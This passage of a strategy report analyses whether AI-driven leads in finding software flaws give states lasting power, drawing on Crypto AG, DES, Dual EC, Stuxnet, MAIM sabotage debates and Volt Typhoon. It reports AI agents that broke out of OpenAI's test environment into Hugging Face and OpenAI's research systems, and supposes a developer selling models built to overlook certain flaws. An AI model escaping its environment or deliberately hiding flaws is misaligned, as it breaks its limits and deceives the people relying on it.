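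The CIA was never the only agency reading these messages. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry, summarised in English in *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known about the weakness since 1993 and had learned to exploit it, later with American consent. Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France had their own alliance, dating from 1976, in which they exchanged the weakened algorithms. The weakness lasted because each state that knew about it preferred reading other people's messages to warning them. Several states could likewise know about the same software flaw, and some might wrongly believe that only they did.

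### Differential cryptanalysis: knowing an attack and staying quiet

In the early 1970s, IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. By 1974 the designers knew of a powerful attack on ciphers of this kind. The attacker gets the target to encipher pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the results differ. The cipher combines each message with a secret key, but the key cancels out when the attacker compares the two:

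(message 1 ⊕ key) ⊕ (message 2 ⊕ key) = message 1 ⊕ message 2

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. DES repeats its scrambling 16 times, and some differences are more likely than others to pass through all 16 rounds. With enough pairs, the attacker can use these patterns to work out the key.

IBM strengthened DES against the attack and kept the attack secret. Coppersmith (1994), one of the designers, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that IBM published the cipher but not the reasons behind its design. After discussions with the NSA, the team had concluded that publishing the reasons would reveal the attack and reduce America's advantage over other countries.

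DES gave its users strong protection against differential cryptanalysis, the attack that IBM and the NSA kept secret. An attacker using it would still need the target to encrypt about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ chosen messages. The NSA may have been able to break weaker ciphers whose designers did not know the method, but there is no public record of which ones it broke, if any. The secrecy also led many people to suspect that IBM and the NSA were hiding a deliberate weakness in DES.

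The lead lasted at least 14 years and ended without a leak. Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas in 1988 to attack a Japanese cipher. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who had been working on it since 1988, followed soon afterwards. Their *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* describes how to break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Outsiders also worked out several of IBM's secret design rules by studying the published cipher. A defense can reveal something about the attack it prevents, as a software patch does.

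### Dual EC DRBG: a lock that someone else could change

Encryption depends on random numbers, because anyone who can predict them can often work out the keys. Dual EC DRBG is a method of generating such numbers. The US standards agency NIST adopted it in the mid-2000s after the NSA had championed it, as CIO reports. The method uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, called P and Q. Suppose whoever picked the points knew a number *d* such that

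P = *d* × Q

That person could predict all of the generator's later output from a small sample. In practice, nobody else could calculate *d* from the points. In theory, this is an ideal NOBUS weakness, since using it requires a number that only one party has.

The standard supplied P and Q without showing where they came from, so users could not tell whether anyone had kept *d*. Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson drew public attention to the danger in 2007. News reports based on leaked NSA documents strengthened the suspicion in 2013, and NIST withdrew the method the next year. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA had *d*, and what the agency gained from it, if anything, is unknown.

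Someone else certainly gained from the design. Juniper Networks sold security equipment that organisations used to connect their offices over encrypted links, and its software used Dual EC with a different Q. In 2012, according to the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, Cryptography Engineering (2015), intruders altered that software. They replaced Juniper's Q with one for which they presumably knew the matching *d*. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues describe in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* how this let an attacker decipher customers' traffic just by listening to it. By changing one constant, the intruders could take over the existing hidden weakness instead of building their own.

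Juniper discovered the change and released a fix in December 2015, so the intruders may have had access for about three years. That period began at least four years after Shumow and Ferguson's warning.

### Would AI-found flaws stay secret as long?

Ultra and differential cryptanalysis stayed secret because there were few capable rivals. Germany did not imagine that anyone would build machines like Bletchley's, and few academics worked on ciphers in the 1970s. A lead in AI gives much weaker protection, because rivals can get an equal model within months. IBM's differential cryptanalysis took 14 years to start appearing in public research, whereas two companies separately found the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026.

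A state could keep its advantage longer if it has something besides the model that its rivals lack, such as a product's private source code or a rare piece of equipment to test. An advantage in finding Linux flaws has no such protection because the code is public.

**Control of the supply** helped Crypto AG's owners most. When an engineer removed a weakness, they could put it back in the next machine. An agency that finds a flaw in somebody else's software can't do that. The vendor may remove the flaw at any time without knowing that the agency was using it, just as the German navy shut Bletchley out in 1942. Even an agency that plants a weakness can lose control of it, as the Juniper case shows.

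AI developers control the models that other countries use to check their software. In theory, a developer could sell some customers a model that overlooks certain flaws, much as Crypto AG sold secure cipher machines to some countries and weakened ones to others. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this. As a precaution, a government that depends on a foreign model could also check its most important code with a model from a different country. One missed flaw would prove little, but it would be worrying if the first model repeatedly missed flaws that weaker models find easily.

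**Restraint in use** makes less sense when a lead is short. Suppose an exploit provides the same amount of intelligence every month, and one bold operation would bring in an extra month's worth at once. By the rule above, the holder should accept a risk of exposure of up to one divided by the number of months left. If the exploit would last five years, about as long as the NSA used EternalBlue, the limit is 1.7%. If a rival will have an equal model in five and a half months and can then be expected to find the flaw, the limit is 18%. The holder has reason to take about eleven times as much risk in the second case, so defenders should probably expect bolder attacks as a lead runs out.

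A state with a large supply of flaws has even less reason for restraint. If the Germans had learned that the Allies were reading one Enigma key, they might have replaced the whole system. But a state whose exploit is exposed usually loses only the flaws that exploit relies on, and if it has hundreds more, it can use those instead.

**Targets that were slow to change** helped in every case where an agency had to keep reading the same equipment. Many governments never got around to replacing their Crypto AG machines, even after the publicity of the 1990s. Old routers and hospital scanners will stay vulnerable just as long, but anyone with a good model can find their flaws, so the holder of such a flaw will have lasting but not exclusive use of it. The phones and browsers of foreign officials are more valuable targets, but they often install updates within days or weeks.

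AI-found flaws in widely available software are therefore unlikely to stay exclusive for anything like the decades that Crypto AG lasted.

### The leads nobody has heard of

These four cases can't show how often secrecy works, because historians can study only the leads that have become public. Former intelligence officials told Miller that the CIA used money from Crypto AG to secretly buy a second company in the same business and support a third, but the documents he obtained give no details of either. If the most successful secrets are still secret, the known cases make leads look shorter than they are.

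The bias can also favor sources that lasted. An agency has little reason to publish an account of a source that failed after three weeks, and few people would read it. The surviving accounts come largely from insiders. Hinsley worked at Bletchley, Coppersmith helped design DES, and the CIA's historians wrote its account of Crypto AG.

A state and its rival can also each have a secret lead at the same time. Until the end of 1942, while Britain was protecting Ultra, the Germans were reading a British naval cipher that the Allies also used for convoys. For part of 1942, they could also read the reports of the American military attaché in Cairo.

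A complete list of the flaws one organisation held, including those it soon lost, would be better evidence than a few famous cases. The RAND study of about 200 exploits came close, but its data end in 2016, before AI could search for flaws at scale. A government could let an independent auditor publish the same figures for its own stockpile after a few years, without naming any product. The most useful figure would be how long each flaw lasted before someone else found it or the vendor removed it, reported separately for flaws found before and after April 2026.

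## Judging whether cyber sabotage could stop a rival's AI project

A state that is ahead at finding software flaws could use them to break into a rival's AI project and slow it down, though a state that is behind has at least as much reason to try. The best-known argument that such sabotage could work is *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that states will sabotage any rival's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which could do far more than find software flaws, but a lead in finding flaws might make the sabotage possible.

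### The argument and its premises

Hendrycks and colleagues start from fear. If a rival builds superintelligence and controls it, the rival may become too powerful to resist. If the rival loses control of it, everyone is in danger. States will therefore want to stop such a project, and for MAIM to work, four things must be true:

1. Rivals can see that a project is becoming dangerous.
2. They can disrupt it.
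3. They can disrupt it again after it recovers.
4. The project's owner believes all this and holds back.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), attacks would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centers. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, explains how this differs from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to punish an attack after it happens, so it has to know who attacked. Under MAIM, a state disables a rival's project before it succeeds, which can work even if the rival never learns who did it.

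In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers a case in which China tries to stop the United States, and gives a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months and, if they do, a 60% chance that the United States backs down. Multiplying all three gives about a 25% chance that the United States backs down after such a delay, while the first two alone give a 42% chance of the delay. These are one researcher's guesses, and they cover every kind of attack up to nuclear strikes, so the odds for cyberattacks alone should be lower.

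### What Stuxnet achieved

The usual precedent for this kind of sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither country has confirmed this.

The attackers behind the Stuxnet worm spent about three years preparing. They had to learn in detail how Iran's enrichment plant worked and get the worm onto computers that were not connected to the internet. In late 2009 and early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program range from slight to two years. The two-year estimate came from American officials, who had reason to view the operation favorably. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium kept growing in the meantime.

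Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) argues that attacks like Stuxnet are so complex that they mainly suit strong states, and only slightly increase their power over weaker ones. Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) concludes that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. But Slayton estimates that both sides valued the outcome at about a hundred times what they spent on it, so the expense probably had little influence on either. A state that feared a rival's superintelligence would probably worry about the expense even less.

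Iran built up its own hacking forces after the Stuxnet attack. American officials blamed Iran for a 2012 attack that wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and for other attacks that disrupted the websites of American banks. Iran might have built these forces anyway, but Stuxnet gave it a motive and an example to study.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to America's continuing effort to hold back Iran's nuclear program. Stuxnet did not persuade Iran to give up enrichment, and a secret attack could hardly have served as a warning. Cyber sabotage alone was not enough, since Israel and the United States still bombed Natanz in June 2025.

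A delay that hardly matters to a nuclear program could still matter in AI. If sabotage delayed every rival by two months, the defender's five-day head start in the earlier middle case would grow to about 65 days. But a state whose lead lasts five or six months can't spend three years preparing, so it would have to start long before it had the lead. A better model would speed up the search for flaws but would probably help less with learning how a rival's systems fit together.

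### What an attacker could damage

Iran's centrifuges were fragile, hard to replace quickly and mostly in one plant. The parts of an AI project differ in how easily a rival can see them and how easily their owner can replace them.

| Target | Can a rival see it? | Can the developer replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data center | Yes, from its size and power use | Slowly, though work can move to another site |
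| Training run | Only partly from outside | Quickly, from a saved copy, if someone notices the damage |
| Model weights | No, without getting inside | Quickly, from a backup |
| Research staff | Often by name, but not what they are working on | Slowly |

Data centers are the closest equivalent to Natanz. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest ones hold hardware worth billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily put underground. But a cyberattack is more likely to shut a data center down than to destroy it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that a developer can rebuild a destroyed center or train elsewhere.

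During training, developers regularly save copies of the partly trained model. If they save one every six hours, a sudden crash sets training back by about three hours on average, plus the time to restart. Unnoticed damage is worse, because every later copy contains it. Delaney suggests that an attacker could also just claim to have tampered with a model. Training would continue, but the owner might be afraid to use the model for military work, which is the use its rivals fear most.

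Deleting a model's weights achieves little if the developer has a backup, and stealing them helps the thief without delaying the developer. A cyberattack also can't erase the expertise that researchers have spent years acquiring. It could slow their work indirectly if the developer suspects an insider and stops letting its teams see each other's work.

Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years, a longer delay than most cyberattacks could cause. Blocking that supply depends mainly on control of factories and trade, so a lead in finding software flaws adds little.

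### Attacking more than once

A single interruption rarely stops a project, so the attacker has to keep coming back. If attacks come at regular intervals and each costs the project the same amount of time, then

time with sabotage = time without it × interval between attacks ÷ (interval − delay from each attack)

Take an invented project that needs 12 months, and suppose each attack costs it one month.

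| Successful attack every | Project takes |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 14.4 months |
| 3 months | 18 months |
| 6 weeks | 36 months |

A lead in finding flaws would help the attacker most by shortening the interval between attacks. Stuxnet used four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed, and Microsoft fixed them after the worm became public. An attacker with hundreds of other flaws could try again sooner. But the defender also learns from each attack, so the interval will probably grow unless the attacker's tools improve faster than the defenses.

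Sabotaging one company delays its country less than it delays the company. If a saboteur had stopped Anthropic completely in April 2026, the United States would have reached the same level of cyber ability within about three months through OpenAI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold, counts at least a dozen American labs developing frontier models, some of which work at many sites. China also has several labs, including Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

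One flaw in widely used software might let an attacker reach several of these companies at once. But an attack that spreads through common software is hard to contain. Stuxnet spread to many computers far from its target at Natanz, and a saboteur's own AI labs probably run the same operating systems as the rival's, so the attack could reach them too.

### Seeing the right project

Arnold accepts that spies can count chips and data centers but doubts that they can judge from those counts how close a rival is to superintelligence. A better algorithm may matter more than another data center. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which had needed far less money and equipment than comparable American models, and senior American officials said it surprised them.

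A state might miss a real breakthrough, or needlessly attack a rival that is stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service. False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that five of a rival's 100 large AI projects are dangerous, and that spies recognise 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flag 10% of the rest. On average, they would raise 14 alarms, of which 9.5 would be false.

In spring 2026, a US military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report that wrongly indicated a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on CNN's reporting. The case did not involve sabotaging AI, but a rival's progress in machine learning is much harder to check than a ship's cargo.

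Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the AI race creates these dangers with or without MAIM. They also think the most dangerous stage would be slow enough to notice. They call this stage an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help, and say that under most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They want states to agree on inspections of data centers so that they don't have to rely on spies. Arnold objects that some of the proposed inspection tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late. Spies who get close enough to judge a rival's progress could also steal its methods, so the rival has good reason to keep them out.

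### Would the rival believe the threat?

A software flaw makes a poor threat because a rival will fix it once it is revealed, whereas a government can display a missile without weakening it. If the government reveals nothing, the rival may think it is bluffing. The government could carry out a small attack as proof, but that would use up one of its ways into the rival's systems and put the rival on alert.

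It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a developer could move towards superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a clear enough trigger and that vague warnings can work too. They point out that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, although the United States has never said exactly how it would respond to one. The comparison is limited because a blackout is obvious, whereas AI systems may take over research one task at a time.

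Michael Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND doubted the threat for another reason. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates their view that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This objection applies most strongly to missile strikes. Cyberattacks could reach more places at once, but their effects are less certain.

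The RAND critics also argued that a state loses its AI program whether it gives in or is attacked, so it might as well keep going and hope to finish first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because the rival would have to spend time and money on protection. They add that a rival that refused all inspections and kept going would reveal its intentions. This reply is reasonable, but it supports a weaker claim that threats slow a rival down.

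An attack could also start a larger conflict. Wildeford and Delaney note that America's 2018 nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might decide that the risk of nuclear war is worse than the risk of American superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, only missile threats would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Better cybersecurity could therefore leave a rival with only the most violent form of attack.

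A game-theory model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* suggests that states may sabotage each other even when this makes both worse off. The United States and China would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but in the model each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding decisive new weapons or the option of striking first makes the situation less stable, and so does repeating the game, although repetition often helps players cooperate. The model supports the idea that states will want to sabotage each other, but it ends in continuing sabotage, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is supposed to make most attacks unnecessary.

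### Is the leader the harder target?

Hendrycks and Khoja called security at most AI labs "remarkably lax" in September 2025. In an accident in July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents started inside its test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Brockman writes in *The Defender's Window* that they also got through OpenAI's research infrastructure. They used previously unknown flaws and passwords that had leaked onto the internet. A foreign intelligence service would have a harder start because it would begin outside OpenAI's systems, but it would have human experts and more time.

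OpenAI has since used its models to find weaknesses in its own systems. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes an internal emergency in which more than 250 people worked on over 100 service areas and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. The company also found that some fixes its engineers had approved were not yet running on all its machines. On November 2, OpenAI said it was preparing another round with researchers from the security firm Cathedral.

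OpenAI measures the defenders' head start against open-weight models, but a state attacker may have a stronger model. Still, the leading developer can search its own code, which outsiders can't read, with a model that nobody else has. Its systems are therefore probably harder to break into than a follower's, at least where it has installed the fixes, though a better model does less to stop an employee from leaking a password.

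Sabotaging the leader also achieves more than sabotaging a follower. A follower can close the gap by delaying only the companies ahead of it, perhaps two or three, but a leader has to delay every developer close behind to widen it, because any of them can publish an equal model. The leader therefore has more to lose from routine state sabotage of AI projects, even if it is better at sabotage than its rivals.

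A state with hidden access to a rival's systems may attack sooner if the rival improves its defenses, because the next security search could end that access. Arnold describes a similar spiral, in which each side strikes early because it expects the other to. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might even forgo the strongest cybersecurity so that rivals can keep watching and don't turn to missiles. But weaker security would also help criminals and thieves, and few developers would accept it for an agreement that doesn't yet exist.

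Other RAND work recommends the opposite. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while making their own more resilient by spreading them out, hiding parts of them and building in spare capacity. Mazarr compares this resilience to the Cold War, when neither superpower could gain by striking first because the other's weapons would survive. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want an AI industry that can survive an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, fear that a secretive, heavily protected race would cause panic.

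Much of this disagreement is about secrecy, but a developer can become more resilient without hiding anything. Offline backups and spare computing capacity at a second site make an attack less worthwhile, and inspectors can still see how large the project is. The developer could test its resilience each year by simulating the loss of its largest data center and counting the days until training resumes. If training can resume in three days, a rival has little to gain from an attack that risks war.

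## Judging whether a brief lead gives lasting power

Even if cyber sabotage can't stop a rival's AI project, a state that is ahead at finding software flaws could use its lead in other ways. The lead will probably last only a few months, so it gives lasting power only if the state uses that time to get something it can keep after rivals catch up.

| Use of the lead | Example | What the holder may keep |
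|---|---|---|
| Spying | Copying a ministry's files | The information, while it is still true and relevant |
| Disruption in war | Cutting off an army's communications | Territory that its forces take in the meantime |
| Threats | Demanding an end to sanctions | The concession, unless the rival later reverses it |
| Planting hidden access | Staying unnoticed inside a power company | The access, until someone finds and removes it |

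The codebreaking cases show how valuable spying can be. The evidence that states can win concessions with cyber threats is much weaker.

### Why cyber threats rarely win concessions

The Cato Institute's *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019) counts 272 documented cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Only 11 of them (4%) seem to have produced even a temporary political concession. That share probably understates how often cyber threats work, because most of the operations were spying or minor disruption, many of the attackers may not have wanted a concession, and governments may hide the concessions they make. But in all 11 cases, the attacker also applied other pressure, such as sanctions or military threats.

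*Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* (Lonergan and Poznansky, 2023) sets out several conditions that any threat must meet to succeed. The target must understand the demand, believe that the threatening state can and will attack, and expect the attack to hurt more than giving in. It must also trust that giving in will prevent the attack.

A cyber threat is hard to make credible, because proving it means revealing a flaw that the rival can then fix. In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), Gartzke calls weapons that rely on such flaws "use and lose". Gartzke also points out that an anonymous attacker can't win a concession, because the victim doesn't know whom to concede to. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that attacks may become harder to trace if many attackers use similar AI tools, which would help a saboteur but hinder a state that wants credit for an outage.

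The harm is also uncertain and often brief. Engineers can usually restore a power grid or an airport's computers fairly quickly, so Gartzke expects cyberattacks to have lasting political effects only when military force or something similar follows. *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, a Hear This Idea interview with the ETH Zurich researcher, adds that past operations often look messier and less successful than media coverage suggested. In a 2018 article, *A Matter of Time*, Smeets argued that cyber weapons are unusually short-lived. How soon one expires depends on the flaw, the attacker's access, the damage the weapon does, and how the attacker and defender behave.

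A state that gives in to cyber coercion can't check that the attacker has left its networks or given up its other exploits. *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2017) concludes that cyber power has limited value for coercion on its own but is much more useful alongside other kinds of power.

Weaker targets can be easier to coerce. In 2014, hackers whom the US government linked to North Korea destroyed data at Sony Pictures, published its emails and demanded that it withdraw a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. Sony cancelled the film's release after the hackers threatened cinemas with violence, but later released it online and in some cinemas. An essay in War on the Rocks cites the case as evidence that cyberspace favors strong states, and argues that the United States could coerce weaker opponents in a similar way.

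Lonergan and Poznansky also warn against judging cyber threats by too high a standard. Sanctions and bombing often fail to win concessions too, but leaders still use them because they have nothing better. A government should therefore expect rivals to try cyber threats even if it doesn't expect the threats to work.

### Blackouts and modems in Ukraine

Russia's attacks on Ukraine are the best evidence of what cyber disruption can do against a weaker state. Maschmeyer (2021) studied five of them in *The Subversive Trilemma* and found a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Speed is how quickly an operation has an effect after it starts. Intensity is how severe the effect is and how many targets it reaches. Control is how much influence the attacker has over the hacked systems and the consequences. Improving one tends to make the other two worse, because an attacker has to work secretly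 through systems that somebody else built.

| Operation | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Computers down for up to 20 hours; the vote went ahead |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without power for up to 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv without power for 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Lasting destruction of data, in Ukraine and far beyond it |
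| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Limited disruption |

The 2015 attack on Ukrainian power companies affected less than 1% of the country's population, and staff ended the blackout by switching to manual control. All the affected companies had discovered the intruders months earlier but did nothing about them, so the attackers were lucky to get as far as they did.

In 2016, the attackers had better malware that could in theory have damaged equipment and caused outages lasting days. But the malware contained a mistake, and the operators, who had learned from the 2015 attack, restored power even faster than they had then. Maschmeyer found that neither blackout noticeably helped Russia.

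Maschmeyer attributes a significant effect on the balance of power to only one of the five operations, NotPetya. The attackers prepared it quickly and did enormous damage, but they lost control of its spread. It also used EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw that Microsoft had already patched, so Russia did not need a lead in finding flaws to carry it out.

The attack on the satellite company Viasat was better timed. On February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded, it disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia. Ukraine's armed forces used the network, and a Ukrainian official, Victor Zhora, first described a huge loss of communications. He later said that the military had mainly used land lines, with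 satellites as a backup.

Viasat had to send out almost 30,000 replacement modems, so the damage was harder to reverse than a blackout. But Ukraine soon had other satellite equipment, and Russia failed to take Kyiv. Viasat said the intruders had entered through a badly configured remote-access device, so once again the attackers may not have needed a secret flaw.

### When to use an exploit and when to wait

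A state with a secret exploit can use it now or save it for a more important occasion. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled this choice with four quantities:

- **Stealth (*S*)** is the chance that the exploit will still work next year if the holder uses it now.
- **Persistence (*P*)** is the chance that it will still work next year if the holder doesn't use it.
- **Stakes** are what the holder would gain by using it this year. The holder knows this year's stakes but only the odds for later years.
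- **The discount rate (*w*)** is what a gain next year is worth today. At 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now.

The holder chooses a threshold and uses the exploit only in years when the stakes reach it. If *p* is the chance of that in any year, and *G* is the average gain when it happens, the exploit's value *V* is

*V* = *p* × (*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *p*) × *wPV*

The first part covers years when the holder uses the exploit, and the second covers years when it waits. Solving for *V* gives

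*V* = *pG* ÷ [(1 − *wP*) + *pw*(*P* − *S*)]

In the paper's example, the roll of a fair die sets the stakes each year. The discount rate is 0.9 and stealth is half of persistence. With a persistence of 0.9 and a threshold of 3, the holder on average acts in four years out of six and gains 4.5 each time. The value is then 3 ÷ (0.19 + 0.27), or 6.52. The table repeats the calculation for other cases, with the best threshold in bold.

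| Act when the stakes are at least | Persistence 0.9 | Persistence 0.7 | Persistence 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.88 | 5.11 | **4.27** |
| 2 | 6.32 | **5.27** | 4.22 |
| 3 | **6.52** | 5.17 | 3.95 |
| 4 | 6.37 | 4.74 | 3.42 |

Older studies of rediscovery suggest a persistence of roughly 0.9. A rival with an equally capable AI model might lower it to 0.4. The exploit would then lose about a third of its value, and the holder would do best to use it at once, however low the stakes.

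International crises are rarer and more serious than a die suggests. If the six possible stakes are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the same formula gives a best threshold of 16 at a persistence of 0.9 and 4 at a persistence of 0.4. The holder still waits for something important, but does not hold out for the highest stakes, such as a war.

A large supply of exploits favors early use, much as high stealth does. In the die example, with persistence at 0.8, the best threshold falls from 3 to 1 as stealth rises from 0.1 to 0.8.

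A University of Kent blog post criticized the model for requiring users to guess probabilities and measure things nobody can measure, such as an attack's effect. That is a good reason to distrust any particular threshold, but it matters less for the direction of the result, which was the same with both sets of stakes. A more serious limitation is that the target in the model doesn't respond, whereas a real one might retaliate.

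Axelrod and Iliev also applied the model to a case outside computing. In 2010, China stopped exporting rare-earth materials to Japan during a dispute over a detained ship's captain. Japan released the captain within three days, but importers then invested in other suppliers. Axelrod and Iliev thought China had wasted a weapon it could have saved for a dispute with higher stakes. That judgment now looks wrong, because China's rare-earth controls again gave it strong leverage over the United States in 2025. New mines and refineries take many years to build, whereas a vendor can often fix a known software flaw within weeks.

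### Volt Typhoon: access planted for later

A state can avoid some of the pressure to use an exploit quickly by using it to enter a network quietly and stay there. If the vendor later fixes the flaw, that doesn't remove an intruder who already has working passwords. An exploit with a persistence of 0.4 can therefore provide access with a persistence of 0.9, and the state can then wait for higher stakes.

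China appears to have done something like this. In May 2023, Microsoft and the governments of the United States and four allies reported that a Chinese state-backed group, which Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon, had broken into American infrastructure. In February 2024, US agencies said that the group had been in some networks for at least five years. Its victims ran communications, energy, transport and water systems, many of which held little of use to a spy. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these systems in a crisis or war.

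Planted access can also work as a threat without revealing a flaw, because a victim who discovers it knows that the attacker got in. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that, at a December 2024 meeting in Geneva, Chinese officials had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, which American officials took as a warning. There is no public evidence that the warning changed American policy on Taiwan, and nobody outside China knows how much damage the group could have done.

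The same discovery can be dangerous in a crisis. Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham examine this risk in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020). A government that finds Chinese hackers in its power grid can't easily tell whether they are spying, preparing for a possible war or about to attack, so it may respond as if an attack were coming.

How much a lead adds depends on how fast defenders find the intruders:

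networks still open = networks entered × (1 − monthly removal rate)^months

Suppose a state uses its lead to enter 200 networks. If defenders clear 2% of the remaining intrusions each month, the state still has access to about 60 networks after five years. If they clear 10% a month, it has access to about 56 after one year and probably none after five. At the slower rate, a lead of a few months gives the state years of access, even though its rivals have long had equal models. Owners of infrastructure therefore need to search for intruders as well as install patches. A year without attacks isn't much reassurance, because an attacker with good access may be waiting until the stakes are higher.

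### If exploits come by the hundred

Most research on cyber threats assumes that good exploits are scarce. That assumption looks much weaker after OpenAI's October search produced exploits for 948 Linux flaws. A state with 300 exploits could reveal three as proof and keep the other 297.

Before AI made exploits cheap, Neuman and Poznansky (2016) proposed in *Swaggering in Cyberspace* that a state could privately reveal one of its exploits to a rival. The rival would learn how capable the state is and could guess what else it has. Giving up an expensive exploit would show that the state is serious, and its choice of exploit would show how much it cares about the dispute. Because the message is private, the rival could give in without public embarrassment.

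An abundance of exploits therefore weakens Gartzke's argument that a state can't prove its threat without losing its weapon. But it also weakens one of the signals Neuman and Poznansky describe, because giving up a Linux exploit that cost $1,279 shows ability but not much determination. An iPhone exploit worth $5 million would show more, but few states have many of those to spare. A rival with a strong AI model could also start looking for the remaining flaws as soon as it received the message. The method should work best against states without such a model, which are also the easiest to hurt with other kinds of pressure.

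The objection that cyber damage is temporary still holds. Since October 2022, Russian missiles and drones have caused far longer blackouts in Ukraine than hackers did in 2015 and 2016, and Ukraine has kept fighting. A Carnegie Endowment paper compares Russia's cyber campaign with earlier bombing of civilian infrastructure, which also tended to fail to force concessions. Neuman and Poznansky themselves expect cyber threats to win only minor concessions. A threatening state with a large supply of exploits also finds it harder to make a believable promise to stop, because its rival cannot count the exploits it has left.

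AI could ease the trade-off between speed and control that Maschmeyer found, but finding flaws was only part of the work in the 2015 attack. The attackers needed about five months to reach the power companies' control systems and another 14 to learn how to operate them. Even if AI had eliminated the first five months, the other 14 would have been longer than a typical lead. A strong model might shorten that learning too, since Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, but it had ten attempts, which a real attacker wouldn't get at the same power station.

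Some delays have nothing to do with technology. According to another essay in War on the Rocks, US Cyber Command is slow because its organisation was built for patient intelligence work. A better model wouldn't change who has to approve an operation. Replying to criticism from Healey (2022), Maschmeyer (2022) argued that cyber operations tend to work less well as the goal becomes more important and urgent. Gaining permanent power before a lead runs out is both important and urgent. With hundreds of exploits, a state could attack many more targets at once, but it would also have more chances to cause unintended damage. So AI probably weakens the finding about speed more than the one about control.

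The research on failed threats gives no reason to think that the benefits of spying are only temporary. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people, and patching software cannot make those records secret again. Stolen research is less certain to help. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in 2019 that states struggle to copy advanced weapons from stolen designs because only experienced engineers have much of the necessary skill. A stolen AI model is easy to use but may be out of date within a year.

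If Gartzke is right that cyberattacks need military force behind them, a state with a strong army could still make lasting gains by attacking while its enemy's communications are down and keeping what it captures. A state that waits for a suitable war is unlikely to get one during its lead. If such wars start at random, once a decade on average, the chance that one starts during a lead of five and a half months is under 5%. But a state that already wants a war can start it during the lead. Governments should therefore worry most about a lead held by a state with a territorial claim and forces ready to act on it.

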